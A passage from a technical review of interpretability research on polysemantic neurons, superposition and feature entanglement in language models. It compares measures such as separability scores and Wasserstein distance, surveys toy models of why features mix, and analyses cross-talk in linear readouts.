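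Across both models, separability correlates with the average ΔAcc of four partial-suppression methods (r = 0.77). This is weaker support for the score than it seems, because the raw layers are mostly low on both measures and the dictionaries mostly high. Any property that distinguishes the two would produce a similar correlation. The edits also take place immediately before the model picks its output token, so some may just block the word "sports" without changing the model's representation of sport.

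### Neurons that separate similar inputs

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) use "entangled" differently in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*. They call a neuron highly entangled if it gives very different outputs for similar inputs. A neuron can meet this definition without responding to several unrelated features, and the definition does not depend on whether features can be read or edited independently.

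Their neurons are rows of the MLP's weight matrices, and a neuron's output is the dot product of its weights w with an input vector x, before any nonlinear function. The measure of entanglement in this sense is called mapping difficulty. For each pair of inputs, one divides the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs, after scaling both, and then averages over the pairs:

mapping difficulty = mean of (|yᵢ − yⱼ| / Nᵧ) / (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ / Nₓ), where yᵢ = w · xᵢ.

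Nₓ is the largest distance between any two inputs, and Nᵧ is the median distance between two outputs. If two inputs are half the maximum distance apart and their outputs are the median distance apart, the pair contributes 1/0.5 = 2. If the inputs are a tenth of the maximum distance apart and the outputs are three times the median distance apart, the pair contributes 3/0.1 = 30. In a longer version of the paper, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024) explain that they scale outputs by the median because the pairs they want to find inflate the mean, and a few extreme pairs determine the maximum.

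Mapping difficulty requires comparing many pairs of inputs, so they mostly use a cheaper stand-in. They collect a neuron's outputs over ordinary text, rescale them to mean 0 and variance 1, and compute the Wasserstein distance to a standard bell curve:

W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − φ⁻¹(z)| dz.

Here F⁻¹(z) is the output below which a fraction z of the neuron's outputs fall, and φ⁻¹(z) is the corresponding value for the bell curve. The distance is in effect the average gap between each output and the value at the same rank in the bell curve. A typical neuron in Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.050, while one of the most irregular had 0.524. A neuron that produced only two values, equally often, would have a distance of about 0.54.

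The stand-in matches mapping difficulty reasonably well. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) listed the top 1% of neurons by each measure in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The two lists shared roughly 80% to 90% of their neurons in each layer. Simpler descriptions of the distribution's shape, such as its asymmetry, matched mapping difficulty much less well.

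The model's performance depends heavily on these neurons. Sawmya and colleagues took the 3% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in every MLP matrix of Llama-3-8B and pruned them with SparseGPT, which sets most of a neuron's weights to zero and adjusts the rest to compensate. Perplexity rose much more than when they pruned a random 3%, and also more than when they pruned the neurons with the largest weights or the most variable outputs. Mathematical and general reasoning also got much worse. Performance collapsed when at least 95% of these neurons' weights were removed, but not when the same was done to random neurons.

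A compressed model works worse if these neurons keep all their weights. When the researchers removed 80% of the weights in Llama-2-7B evenly, perplexity was 33.3. When they left the top 3% of neurons untouched and removed more weights from the others to reach the same total, perplexity was 40.4.

The researchers also sorted a layer's inputs into 16 groups and gave each group its own pruned copy of the weights. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, Wasserstein distance fell within the groups for 98% of the most irregular neurons, by a median of 42%, but mapping difficulty fell by a median of only 9%. So the irregular shape of a neuron's outputs comes largely from pooling different kinds of input, but most of its tendency to push similar inputs apart remains within each kind.

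Kong and colleagues examined how these neurons use negative values. Unlike ReLU, the smooth activation functions in most current models let small negative outputs through. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took the 1% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in each layer and set only their negative values to zero before the activation function. They tested the model on about 350,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 55.2%, where guessing would score 50%.

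The control was well designed. It made the same change to the 40% of neurons with the *lowest* Wasserstein distance, which raised perplexity by a similar amount, and grammar accuracy was 85.9%. On eight tests of other abilities, the control instead lowered scores more, by an average of about 11 points, compared with about 4 for the irregular neurons. Mistral 7B gave similar results. In Qwen3 8B, the effect on grammar was much smaller (a drop from 84.8% to 78.6%) and less specific.

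Surprisingly, many of the individual neurons seem to pick out a single kind of token. In Pythia 1.4B, one neuron separates "and" from other tokens, another separates numerals, and another separates determiners such as "the". A neuron that detects one grammatical category should have a high mapping difficulty, because "the" and "for" can have similar vectors even though only "the" is a determiner. Sawmya and colleagues regard these neurons as a manifestation of polysemanticity, but neither measure requires a neuron to mix features. Kong and colleagues describe the phenomenon as complementary to several features sharing a neuron.

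The two meanings can even lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron. If a neuron's outputs form one narrow cluster for one of two labels and another narrow cluster, well away from the first, for the other label, its separability score is 1. Fereidouni and colleagues would take this as a sign that the neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it stands for one thing. But its outputs across both labels form two clusters, so its Wasserstein distance is close to 0.54, and Sawmya and colleagues would class it as highly entangled.

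### Measuring the side effects of edits

The most direct way to test whether concepts can be changed independently is to change each one and measure the effect on all of them. The results form a table with one row for each concept edited and one column for each concept measured. Ideally, the diagonal entries are large and all the others are zero.

One can calculate this table for linear readouts. If an edit adds feature i's direction wᵢ to the hidden vector, and the readout for feature j takes the dot product of that vector with a direction vⱼ, the reading for feature j changes by vⱼ · wᵢ. When every readout uses its feature's own direction, the side effects are the interference between the features. This is zero for features at right angles and −0.5 for each pair of French, football and legal, whose directions are 120 degrees apart.

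No choice of readout directions makes all the side effects zero if there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for d features in m dimensions when all directions have length 1 and each feature is read along its own direction. The squared side effects, added up over all ordered pairs of different features, come to at least

d(d − m) / m.

For three features in a plane, this lower bound is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The 120-degree arrangement has six side effects of −0.5, whose squares add up to 1.5, so no arrangement has a smaller total.

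In a real layer, the overlap between two feature directions can be tiny. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and fitting 16,384 directions into that space requires a typical overlap of only about 0.02. But many features are active at once, so these small overlaps can add up. If 116 active features each have strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the false signal on an absent feature is typically about 0.2.

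The calculation covers only linear readouts, but the rest of a transformer is nonlinear and may suppress small false signals, so it is worth also measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. The RAVEL benchmark does this by testing whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others.

Researchers can sort concepts into three groups by probing a layer and editing it. Separately steerable concepts can be read from the layer and changed without changing other concepts. Entangled concepts can also be read, but changing one changes others too. Concepts that the probe cannot read are probably not encoded, although a linear probe may miss a feature that a nonlinear decoder would find.

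The line between the first two groups depends on the method as well as the layer. With APP and the 65k dictionary, Fereidouni and colleagues' DBpedia classes can almost be steered separately, while parts of speech look entangled. But in a 16k dictionary with 285 active latents per token, AURA, a different method that weakens each latent by a fixed factor, lowered the score for the target part of speech by 50.5 points and for the others by only 7.1. One method's failure to change a concept cleanly is therefore not enough to conclude that the layer entangles it. One should at least try other directions and other kinds of edit first.

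### Choosing a measure

Anyone deciding whether to label single neurons should use the separability score and look at the distributions themselves. Overlap is useful for a quick first look, but only when comparing layers or dictionaries tested on the same labels with lists of the same length. In the residual stream, both measures are worth repeating after a random rotation of the axes. If the scores barely change, they reflect the layer's geometry more than any special meaning of its coordinates.

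Researchers can check whether a layer contains a concept by training a probe and testing it on new texts. Scores for individual neurons are a poor test of this, because a concept spread thinly over a thousand coordinates can be easy to read along one direction but undetectable in any single coordinate. To find out whether two concepts can be monitored separately, researchers can vary one while holding the other fixed and check whether the fixed concept's probe output changes.

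Wasserstein distance and mapping difficulty are useful for finding neurons that a compression method should treat with care or that may be important for grammar, but they are poor evidence of polysemanticity.

Testing whether a feature controls a model's behaviour requires editing the feature. Shi and colleagues rank claims on six levels, with "some decoder can detect the feature" on the lowest and "changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway" on the fifth. Measures of overlap and separability can support only the lowest level. A suppression test can provide evidence for the fifth if it reports the effect on the target separately from the damage to everything else.

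## Why training mixes features together

Training may mix features because a layer has too few dimensions to give each feature its own direction, because random starting weights put two features on the same neuron, or because the features tend to occur together. Researchers have produced each kind of mixing in small networks. Widening a layer to get neurons that each represent one feature mainly helps when the cause is too few dimensions.

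### The toy model of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues imagined a large network with one neuron for every feature and asked whether a much smaller layer could store the same features and return them. Their inputs are made-up lists of feature strengths. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model stores these strengths as a weighted sum of feature directions, h, and then estimates each one from h:

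estimate of fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ).

The model uses the same direction wᵢ to store a feature and to read it. The bias bᵢ is a constant that it learns for each feature. Training tries to minimise the average of

loss = Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − estimate of fᵢ)²,

where the sum covers all features and Iᵢ is a feature's importance, meaning how much errors on it cost.

When the researchers left out the ReLU, the model stored only as many features as it had dimensions, starting with the most important. The loss of such a linear model comes down to two costs:

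Σ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The left-hand sum is the loss from not representing features, and it shrinks as the lengths of their direction vectors approach 1. The right-hand sum covers all pairs of different features and is the loss from interference. In a linear model, fitting in an extra feature always adds at least as much loss from interference as representing that feature removes.

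The ReLU removes some interference between features. When only feature i is present, with strength 1, the estimate for an absent feature j is ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ). If the two directions have a negative dot product, the ReLU sets the false signal to zero. If the dot product is slightly positive, say 0.1, a bias of −0.1 removes the signal. The bias also lowers the estimate when feature j is present, but a longer wⱼ can offset this.

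Mixing features works best when they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The ReLU can remove interference from the estimates for absent features, but features that are present at the same time still interfere with each other. With five independent features, two or more are present together on 81% of inputs if each is present half of the time, but on only 8% if each is present 10% of the time.

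Elhage and colleagues trained the model to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the model stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In a further experiment, the model had one dimension for two features, and the researchers varied how rare both features were and how important the second was relative to the first. Depending on these settings, the model left out the second feature, represented only that feature, or represented both in the same dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. In larger models with equally important features, the feature directions formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The researchers suspected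 that this neat geometry was partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

### Two features in one dimension

The one-neuron code described earlier shows why sharing a neuron helps. Suppose French and football are each present independently with probability p, and each has strength 1 when present. The layer stores h, which is French minus football. The readout estimates French as ReLU(h) and football as ReLU(−h). The alternative is to store French alone and always estimate football as zero.

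| Features present | Probability | h when they share | Squared error when they share | Squared error without football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Football only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Sharing fails only when both features are present and cancel out, so its average error is 2p². Ignoring football gives an average error of p(1 − p) + p² = p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, the average error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 when football is ignored.

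The exact threshold depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues point out that a decoder can do better on a feature it ignores by always outputting the feature's average instead of zero. This lowers the loss from ignoring football to p(1 − p), so sharing with the ReLU readout is better only when p is below 1/3.

With the ReLU readout, the recovery score for this code approaches 1 as p falls, because each feature's error of p² shrinks faster than its variance of p(1 − p). The best linear readout stays at 1/2. Its R² is the squared correlation between French and h. The covariance of French with h is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so

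R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2.

Half of the variation in h comes from football, and a linear readout cannot discard it. This is true however rarely the two features coincide, because the probability cancels out.

### How much sharing can gain

Several theorists have since studied larger versions of the model. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved bounds for a close variant with m dimensions. They made all features equally important, allowed negative strengths and replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. They calculated how far the best weights could reduce the error, compared with a model that always outputs zero.

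If the directions don't overlap, the reduction is at most of order pm, and a linear readout does no better. With overlapping directions and the cube, the reduction can reach order pm³ if there are more than m³ features and each is present with probability below about 1/m³. In ten dimensions that is roughly a hundred times as much, ignoring constants that the theorem does not specify. For more common features, the upper and lower bounds don't match, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

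Ivanitskiy and colleagues kept the ReLU but asked only whether the readout identifies which features are present. If n feature directions are spread evenly through m dimensions and overlap little, the readout identifies the right set with high probability as long as the average number of features present is at most of order m/log n. A guarantee for every possible combination holds only up to about √m features at once for the most evenly spread directions. Neither paper proves that training finds such weights.

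Properties other than rarity can also favour sharing. Shi and colleagues describe a related model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) in which features can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise zero, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it can share dimensions when p is below 1/3.

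### From shared directions to shared neurons

The original toy model explains why features might be entangled, but it cannot explain polysemantic neurons because its hidden layer has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer too. They gave this model five neurons and ten features, each three quarters as important as the one before, and kept the best of 1,000 trained networks at each level of sparsity.

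When features were present at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. When they were present 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features still had their own neurons, while the other two neurons shared three features. When features were present only 5% to 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic and together represented eight features. A layer can thus contain both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, and which features get their own neuron depends on their importance.

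This network does not need the hidden ReLU, since its task is only to return the input. If the hidden layer has a bias, the network uses it to shift its neurons into the range where the ReLU leaves values unchanged. In a further experiment, networks trained to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the nonlinearity, also shared neurons between features when the features were sparse.

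### Chance

Polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has at least as many neurons as features (Lecomte et al., 2024, as summarised by Shi and colleagues). Random starting weights can initially associate two features with the same neuron. If training also includes noise or a penalty that encourages sparsity, both features may stay there. Training changes the weights in small steps from their starting values, so it doesn't always reach one feature per neuron. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained networks.

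Two features can land on the same neuron even when a network has neurons to spare. If each of 100 features settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. About five pairs would share one, even though the features need only 100 neurons. With 10,000 neurons, roughly two in five networks would still have at least one collision.

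Such collisions are another reason not to conclude from a polysemantic neuron that the layer lacked room for its features, although real training does not assign features to neurons purely at random.

### Features that rarely or often occur together

The calculation for French and football assumed that they occur independently. If they never occur together, the last row of the table disappears and sharing does no harm. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy model put features in opposite directions when they never occurred together. This may help explain why polysemantic neurons combine such unrelated things. A chemical formula and a nursery rhyme seldom appear in the same passage, so a model loses little by giving them the same neuron.

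Elhage and colleagues also tested features that occur together, making them always present or absent at the same time but with independent strengths. The model gave these linked features perpendicular directions when there was room and put them side by side when there was not. When the linked features were also common, it merged them into one direction and stored only a combination of the two.

Prieto and colleagues explain why giving features similar directions can help. Suppose French and football always have the same strength f and share one dimension, each with a direction of 0.71. The hidden vector is 0.71f + 0.71f = 1.41f, and the reading for either feature is 0.71 × 1.41f = f. Half of each reading is interference from the other feature, but the total is correct without a ReLU. If French appears without football, both readings are half the strength of French, so the arrangement depends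 on the two features reliably appearing together.

If the strengths of many features vary together in only m independent ways, a linear readout can recover them all from m dimensions. Real text only roughly meets this condition, so the interference between features is partly useful and partly false. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of the false part.

Prieto and colleagues tested this on the Wikipedia word lists described earlier, using about 1.6 million samples. January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. No two of these directions were perpendicular, yet a linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. Words connected with the Beatles show how a model can combine both strategies. The network barely detected the word "Beatles" when it was the only input. In real passages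 the band members' names helped, and the network detected "Beatles" better than it did from the word alone in 81% of the samples containing it. When the members' names appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU suppressed the false signal for the band's name.

How much a network relies on helpful interference depends on its width and training. With 200 dimensions, the directions for 10,000 words formed clear clusters of related words, such as sports terms and proper names. With 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The penalty favours overlap because separating features with the ReLU requires a direction of length about 1 for each word, so their squared lengths add up to about 10,000. A linear readout that uses the correlations between words needs a total equal only to the number of dimensions.

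Language models also arrange related features in clusters and months in circles, and developers often train them with weight decay. This makes the explanation plausible, but a circle can have another cause. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which all pairs of cities occurred together equally often. The learned vectors still contained a map of the country, because the network had stored each city's two coordinates. A linear probe could read these with an R² of 0.98 for cities not used to train the probe. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. To decide whether a pattern comes from overlapping features, one should therefore check whether those features occur together in the training data.

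Helpful overlap explains entangled features better than it explains polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated features. A neuron that responds to both "December" and "Christmas" mixes two related features.

### Imitating a wider layer

All the toy models above use features that the researchers defined in advance. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead took the features from a language model trained on short children's stories. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but at most eight can be active for any token. This limit makes the neurons unusually easy to interpret. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to guess which new examples would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary dense model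 that had 1,024 neurons per layer and predicted the stories equally well. Random guessing would score 50%.

The researchers then trained a new dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the middle sparse layer. Given the same inputs, it learned to reproduce the sparse layer's outputs with an error equal to about 8% of their variation. Because the sparse neurons were mostly interpretable, the researchers could treat them as a list of known features and see where each one ended up in the dense layer.

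While a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the average activity across all dense neurons. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what activated a typical dense neuron. These figures are consistent, because if each of 8,192 features uses 20 of 1,024 dense neurons, each dense neuron helps represent 160 features on average.

One dense neuron combined four unrelated jobs from the sparse layer:

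- after "own", predicting parts of the body
- after "they", predicting verbs
- after "together", predicting "again" or "in"
- after "upon", predicting expressions of time

The weights had a similar structure. The researchers averaged the weight vectors of all the sparse neurons, giving most weight to those that contributed most to a given dense neuron. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the neurons. Sparse neurons that were often active together also shared more dense neurons than those that rarely were. This contrasts with the toy model, which used opposite directions for features that never occur together, although features can share a neuron without having similar directions.

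The experiment shows that compressing a sparse layer is enough to produce polysemantic neurons from realistic features. It doesn't show that ordinary training does the same thing. In the experiment, the wide sparse layer existed first and the dense layer was trained only to copy it, whereas in an ordinary transformer the wider network is hypothetical.

### Computing with shared features

An MLP layer has to compute new features as well as store old ones, and computing features takes far more neurons than storing them takes dimensions. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved this for tasks in which each output feature is present only if two particular input features are both present. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed to store d such outputs grows only with log d, if few are present at once. A network with a fixed number of layers that can compute any set of d such outputs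 needs a width of at least order √(d log d). Ignoring constants, a million outputs would take about 20 dimensions to store and about 4,500 neurons to compute. Sharing neurons still saves a great deal, since giving each output its own neuron would take a million. The bound applies to a design that can handle every task in the family, so a particular task may need fewer neurons.

Training does not always produce a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. The network beat a simple solution that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 functions. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed other features into the correct answers. When they removed this mixing, the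 advantage disappeared.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it handled half of the features and ignored the others, even though the features were sparse and neurons were scarce. When the researchers instead raised errors to the fourth power, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, the network spread its neurons over all the features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. So scarce neurons and sparse features are not always enough to make training mix features, because the loss matters too. In storage, by contrast, squared error does lead to sharing. Shi and colleagues, who describe all three studies, caution that the studies cover only one kind of task.

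### Which causes operate in trained transformers

Retraining a network under different conditions could help to distinguish the causes, because they lead to different expectations.

| Cause | With a wider layer | With new random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of room | More features get their own direction or neuron | Just as much sharing, though the combinations may change |
| Chance | Fewer collisions, but some may remain | Different features collide |
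| Features that occur together | Related features move apart once there is room | The same related features overlap |

When Prieto and colleagues widened their word networks, the results matched the prediction in the last row. The months moved to right angles first, while Roman numerals kept an ordered, overlapping arrangement until the network was wider still. Language models are harder to test this way because a wider model may use its extra room to represent more features, leaving its neurons as mixed as before.

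Among Korznikov and colleagues' models, an ordinary dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 67% on the interpretability test, and one with 1,024 scored 61%. That gap is within the margin of error, so using eight times as many neurons had little or no effect, while limiting how many could be active had a large one. The stories may involve far more than 8,192 features. Ordinary training may also put little pressure on a model to separate features, even when it has enough neurons to do so.

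The best-known evidence from large models comes from Liu and colleagues (2025), who fitted the relation between width and loss in open language models. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width m halves this measure of interference. In their toy model, loss falls in the same proportion when most features share dimensions. In the open language models, they found that loss falls as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1.

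This match is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues note that the analysis treats each token as a feature and examines only the output head, the final matrix that turns hidden vectors into token scores. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the vector has dimensions, so some overlap there is unavoidable. The analysis did not measure the intermediate layers, where researchers find polysemantic neurons. Other causes could also produce a similar relation between width and loss.

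Work on toy models has shown that limited room, chance and correlations between features can each cause features to mix. The distillation experiment has shown how compression affects features from a small language model. No one has yet measured how much each cause contributes in transformers trained in the usual way.

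## What goes wrong when a mixed layer is read directly

There are two direct ways to find out what a layer represents. One is to label a neuron based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The other is to take the dot product of the hidden vector with a chosen direction. Labels based on the top-activating texts can look convincing even for random directions. A well-chosen direction is a much better guide, but false signals add up when many features are active at once, and an accurate reading does not prove that the model uses the feature.

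### Labelling neurons by their top examples

Researchers usually label a neuron by running a large body of text through the model, sorting the texts by the neuron's value and looking for something that the top ten or twenty have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested how reliable these labels are in BERT, an older Google model that turns sentences into vectors. The study used the 768 residual-stream coordinates of BERT's final hidden vector and about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two Wikipedia collections and online novels.

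Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for single coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Top examples therefore do have something in common, but this is not evidence that the coordinate itself has a meaning.

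The labels also changed with the source of the text. Coordinate 221 responded most strongly to Quora questions about the meaning of songs, to sentences starting with a date in one of the Wikipedia collections, and to passages in the novels where people take out documents, cards or walkie-talkies. Anyone who had only one of these collections would have found a single clear label for the coordinate and had no reason to doubt it.

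Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences that lie furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one collection have little in common with those furthest along it in another.

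MLP neurons have a privileged basis, so there is more reason to expect them to have meanings of their own, but the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can still mislead. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia, a family of small open language models. For one neuron in the smallest model, 16 of the 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The neuron also responds to "factors" in "prime factors" and to many other unrelated phrases, which someone reading only those examples would not suspect.

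### Splitting a neuron's responses

Several recent methods still interpret individual neurons but give each one more than one meaning. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) split a neuron's responses by size. They found that a neuron's values on texts with the same label roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curve's centre can differ between labels. They assign each label the range within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean, the same cutoff as in the APP edit described earlier. To erase a label, they set a neuron to zero only when its value falls in that label's range.

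They compared this with zeroing the same coordinates regardless of their values. In Llama-3.2-3B they edited 30% of the coordinates in the second-to-last layer. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | Whole coordinates: target | Whole coordinates: others | Ranges: target | Ranges: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Emotions | 79.5 | 69.6 | 79.7 | 59.4 |
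| DBpedia | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Editing ranges instead of whole coordinates reduces the side effects by up to 25 points, but the model still loses most of its ability to recognise the other labels on two of the three datasets. The edit does less harm to the model's handling of ordinary text, where perplexity rises from 7.0 to 8.0 with the AG News ranges, compared with 12.8 when whole coordinates are set to zero.

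Overlapping ranges would explain the remaining damage. If the values for two labels follow bell curves of equal width, with centres one standard deviation apart, the range for one label contains 93% of the other's values, and at three standard deviations it still contains 31%. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify the DBpedia texts, using ranges cut the side effects from 15.4 points to 1.5, so how well ranges work depends heavily on the model and its training.

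*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's responses by description. GPT-4o writes an explanation of the neuron's top examples and breaks it into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". A clustering algorithm then groups conditions with similar wording. GPT-4o rewrites one explanation per group up to five times, keeping versions that better predict the neuron's activations on held-out text.

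In three open models, this method found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the model and layer. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, bringing it to between 0.39 and 0.66. The main comparison is with the same method without rewriting, so it provides little evidence about whether splitting neurons into separate meanings helps.

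The number of meanings also depends on how GPT-4o phrases its explanations. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B received three: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These look more like one meaning at three levels of detail than three unrelated meanings. The method also starts from the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, so it can miss whatever activates it only moderately.

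*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron according to the inputs that activate it. For each strong activation, it multiplies every incoming weight by the value it acts on, which gives the exact contribution of each unit in the previous layer. It then groups activations with similar contributions and gives each group its own subunit.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 from a unit that detects dogs, 2 from one that detects violins, and 1 from one that is active for both. The method could split the neuron into two subunits, with weights (2, 0, 0.5) for dogs and (0, 2, 0.5) for violins. These add up to the original weights, so the subunits' outputs always add up to the neuron's exact value before any nonlinear function is applied.

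In the image model DINOv2, the similarity of the images that most activate a unit rose from 36.2 to 64.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the best competing method. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, while some competing methods lost up to about seven points.

The results for language models are mixed. In Gemma 3 270M, the subunits scored highest when a language model predicted how strongly they activated from a description, but some sparse autoencoders scored higher on the other three interpretability tests. On one of those three, DUNE came first if a unit counted as active only above a quarter of its maximum value. Scores also varied between layers and models.

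DUNE treats each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons can represent the same concept. In an extreme case, a feature spread over a hundred neurons could end up as a hundred fragments. Collecting them requires a readout that combines neurons.

### Reading along a direction

A linear readout along a direction vᵢ does this. As Shi and colleagues write it, the result has three parts:

vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ · r.

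The first term is the signal from feature i. The second is the cross-talk, the total interference from all other features. The third comes from r, the part of the hidden vector that the features do not account for. A feature contributes cross-talk only when it is active, so the number of active features matters more than the number the layer can represent.

In the earlier estimate for Gemma-2-2B, the typical false signal on an absent feature was about 0.2. To see how many errors this causes in a similar case, suppose 16,384 features have random unit-length directions in 2,304 dimensions. On a given token, 100 of them are active at strength 1, r is zero, and each readout uses its feature's own direction.

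The overlap of two random directions in 2304 dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√2304 = 1/48. With 100 features active, the reading for an absent feature is the sum of 100 such overlaps, so its standard deviation is √100/48, or about 0.21. The reading for an active feature is 1 plus almost the same noise, because it overlaps with the other 99 active features.

A threshold of 0.5 lies 2.4 standard deviations above zero, so about 0.8% of absent features, or roughly 130 of 16,284, exceed it by chance. Nearly all of the 100 active features exceed it too. More than half of the features that pass the threshold are therefore absent, even though each individual readout is right more than 99% of the time.

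| Active features | Threshold | Active features found | False features reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 20 | almost always 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 99 | about 130 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 89 | about 3 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 191 | about 730 |

These figures approximate cross-talk with a bell curve. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, simulated random directions in 64 to 512 dimensions and found that this approximation closely matches the observed failure rate when failures are rare.

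In real layers, feature strengths vary and feature directions aren't random. A feature with strength 0.3 would exceed the 0.5 threshold only about one time in six when 100 others are active. If related features have similar directions and tend to occur together, their cross-talk adds up instead of partly cancelling. A readout for "legal" might then give false alarms mainly on texts about politics or business, where they are hardest to notice.

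### How much width a linear readout needs

A more even arrangement of directions would barely help. The Welch bound states that among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, neither the largest overlap nor the root-mean-square overlap can be lower than 0.0193. Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.0208, so the best possible arrangement would reduce cross-talk by only about 7%. If the overlaps still had random signs, about 80 false features would remain.

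Some inputs are much worse than average. If the only active features in the example were the 100 that overlap most positively with any given absent feature, that absent feature would read about 5.9, nearly six times the value for a feature that is present.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how wide a layer must be to rule out such cases. They required a single linear map to recover every feature to within a fixed error ε, whichever k features are active. A width of order k² log d is enough, and the width must be at least of order

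(k² / log k) × log(d / k).

The square arises when all the interference has the same sign. If each of k active features adds an overlap of size μ, the total error is kμ, so keeping it within ε requires μ to be at most ε/k. Overlaps among many directions are typically about 1/√m, so m must be about (k/ε)². For 100 active features and an error of at most 0.5, every overlap must be at most 0.005, a quarter of the typical overlap in the example.

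A nonlinear decoder can work with a hidden layer whose width is of order k log(d/k) by finding the strengths with the smallest total size that reproduce the hidden vector exactly. Adding a bias and an activation function to each linear readout, as a single neuron does, gives almost none of this reduction in width.

The lower bound holds only for very long lists of features. With 100 active features and an error of 0.5, the list would need more than 20 million entries, so the theorem does not say how wide a layer must be for 16,384 features. (16,384 dimensions would obviously be enough.)

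It also guards against inputs that may never occur. Vompa instead fixes one set of active features and draws the directions at random. Without noise, all readings are then within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k / ε²) × ln(2d / δ).

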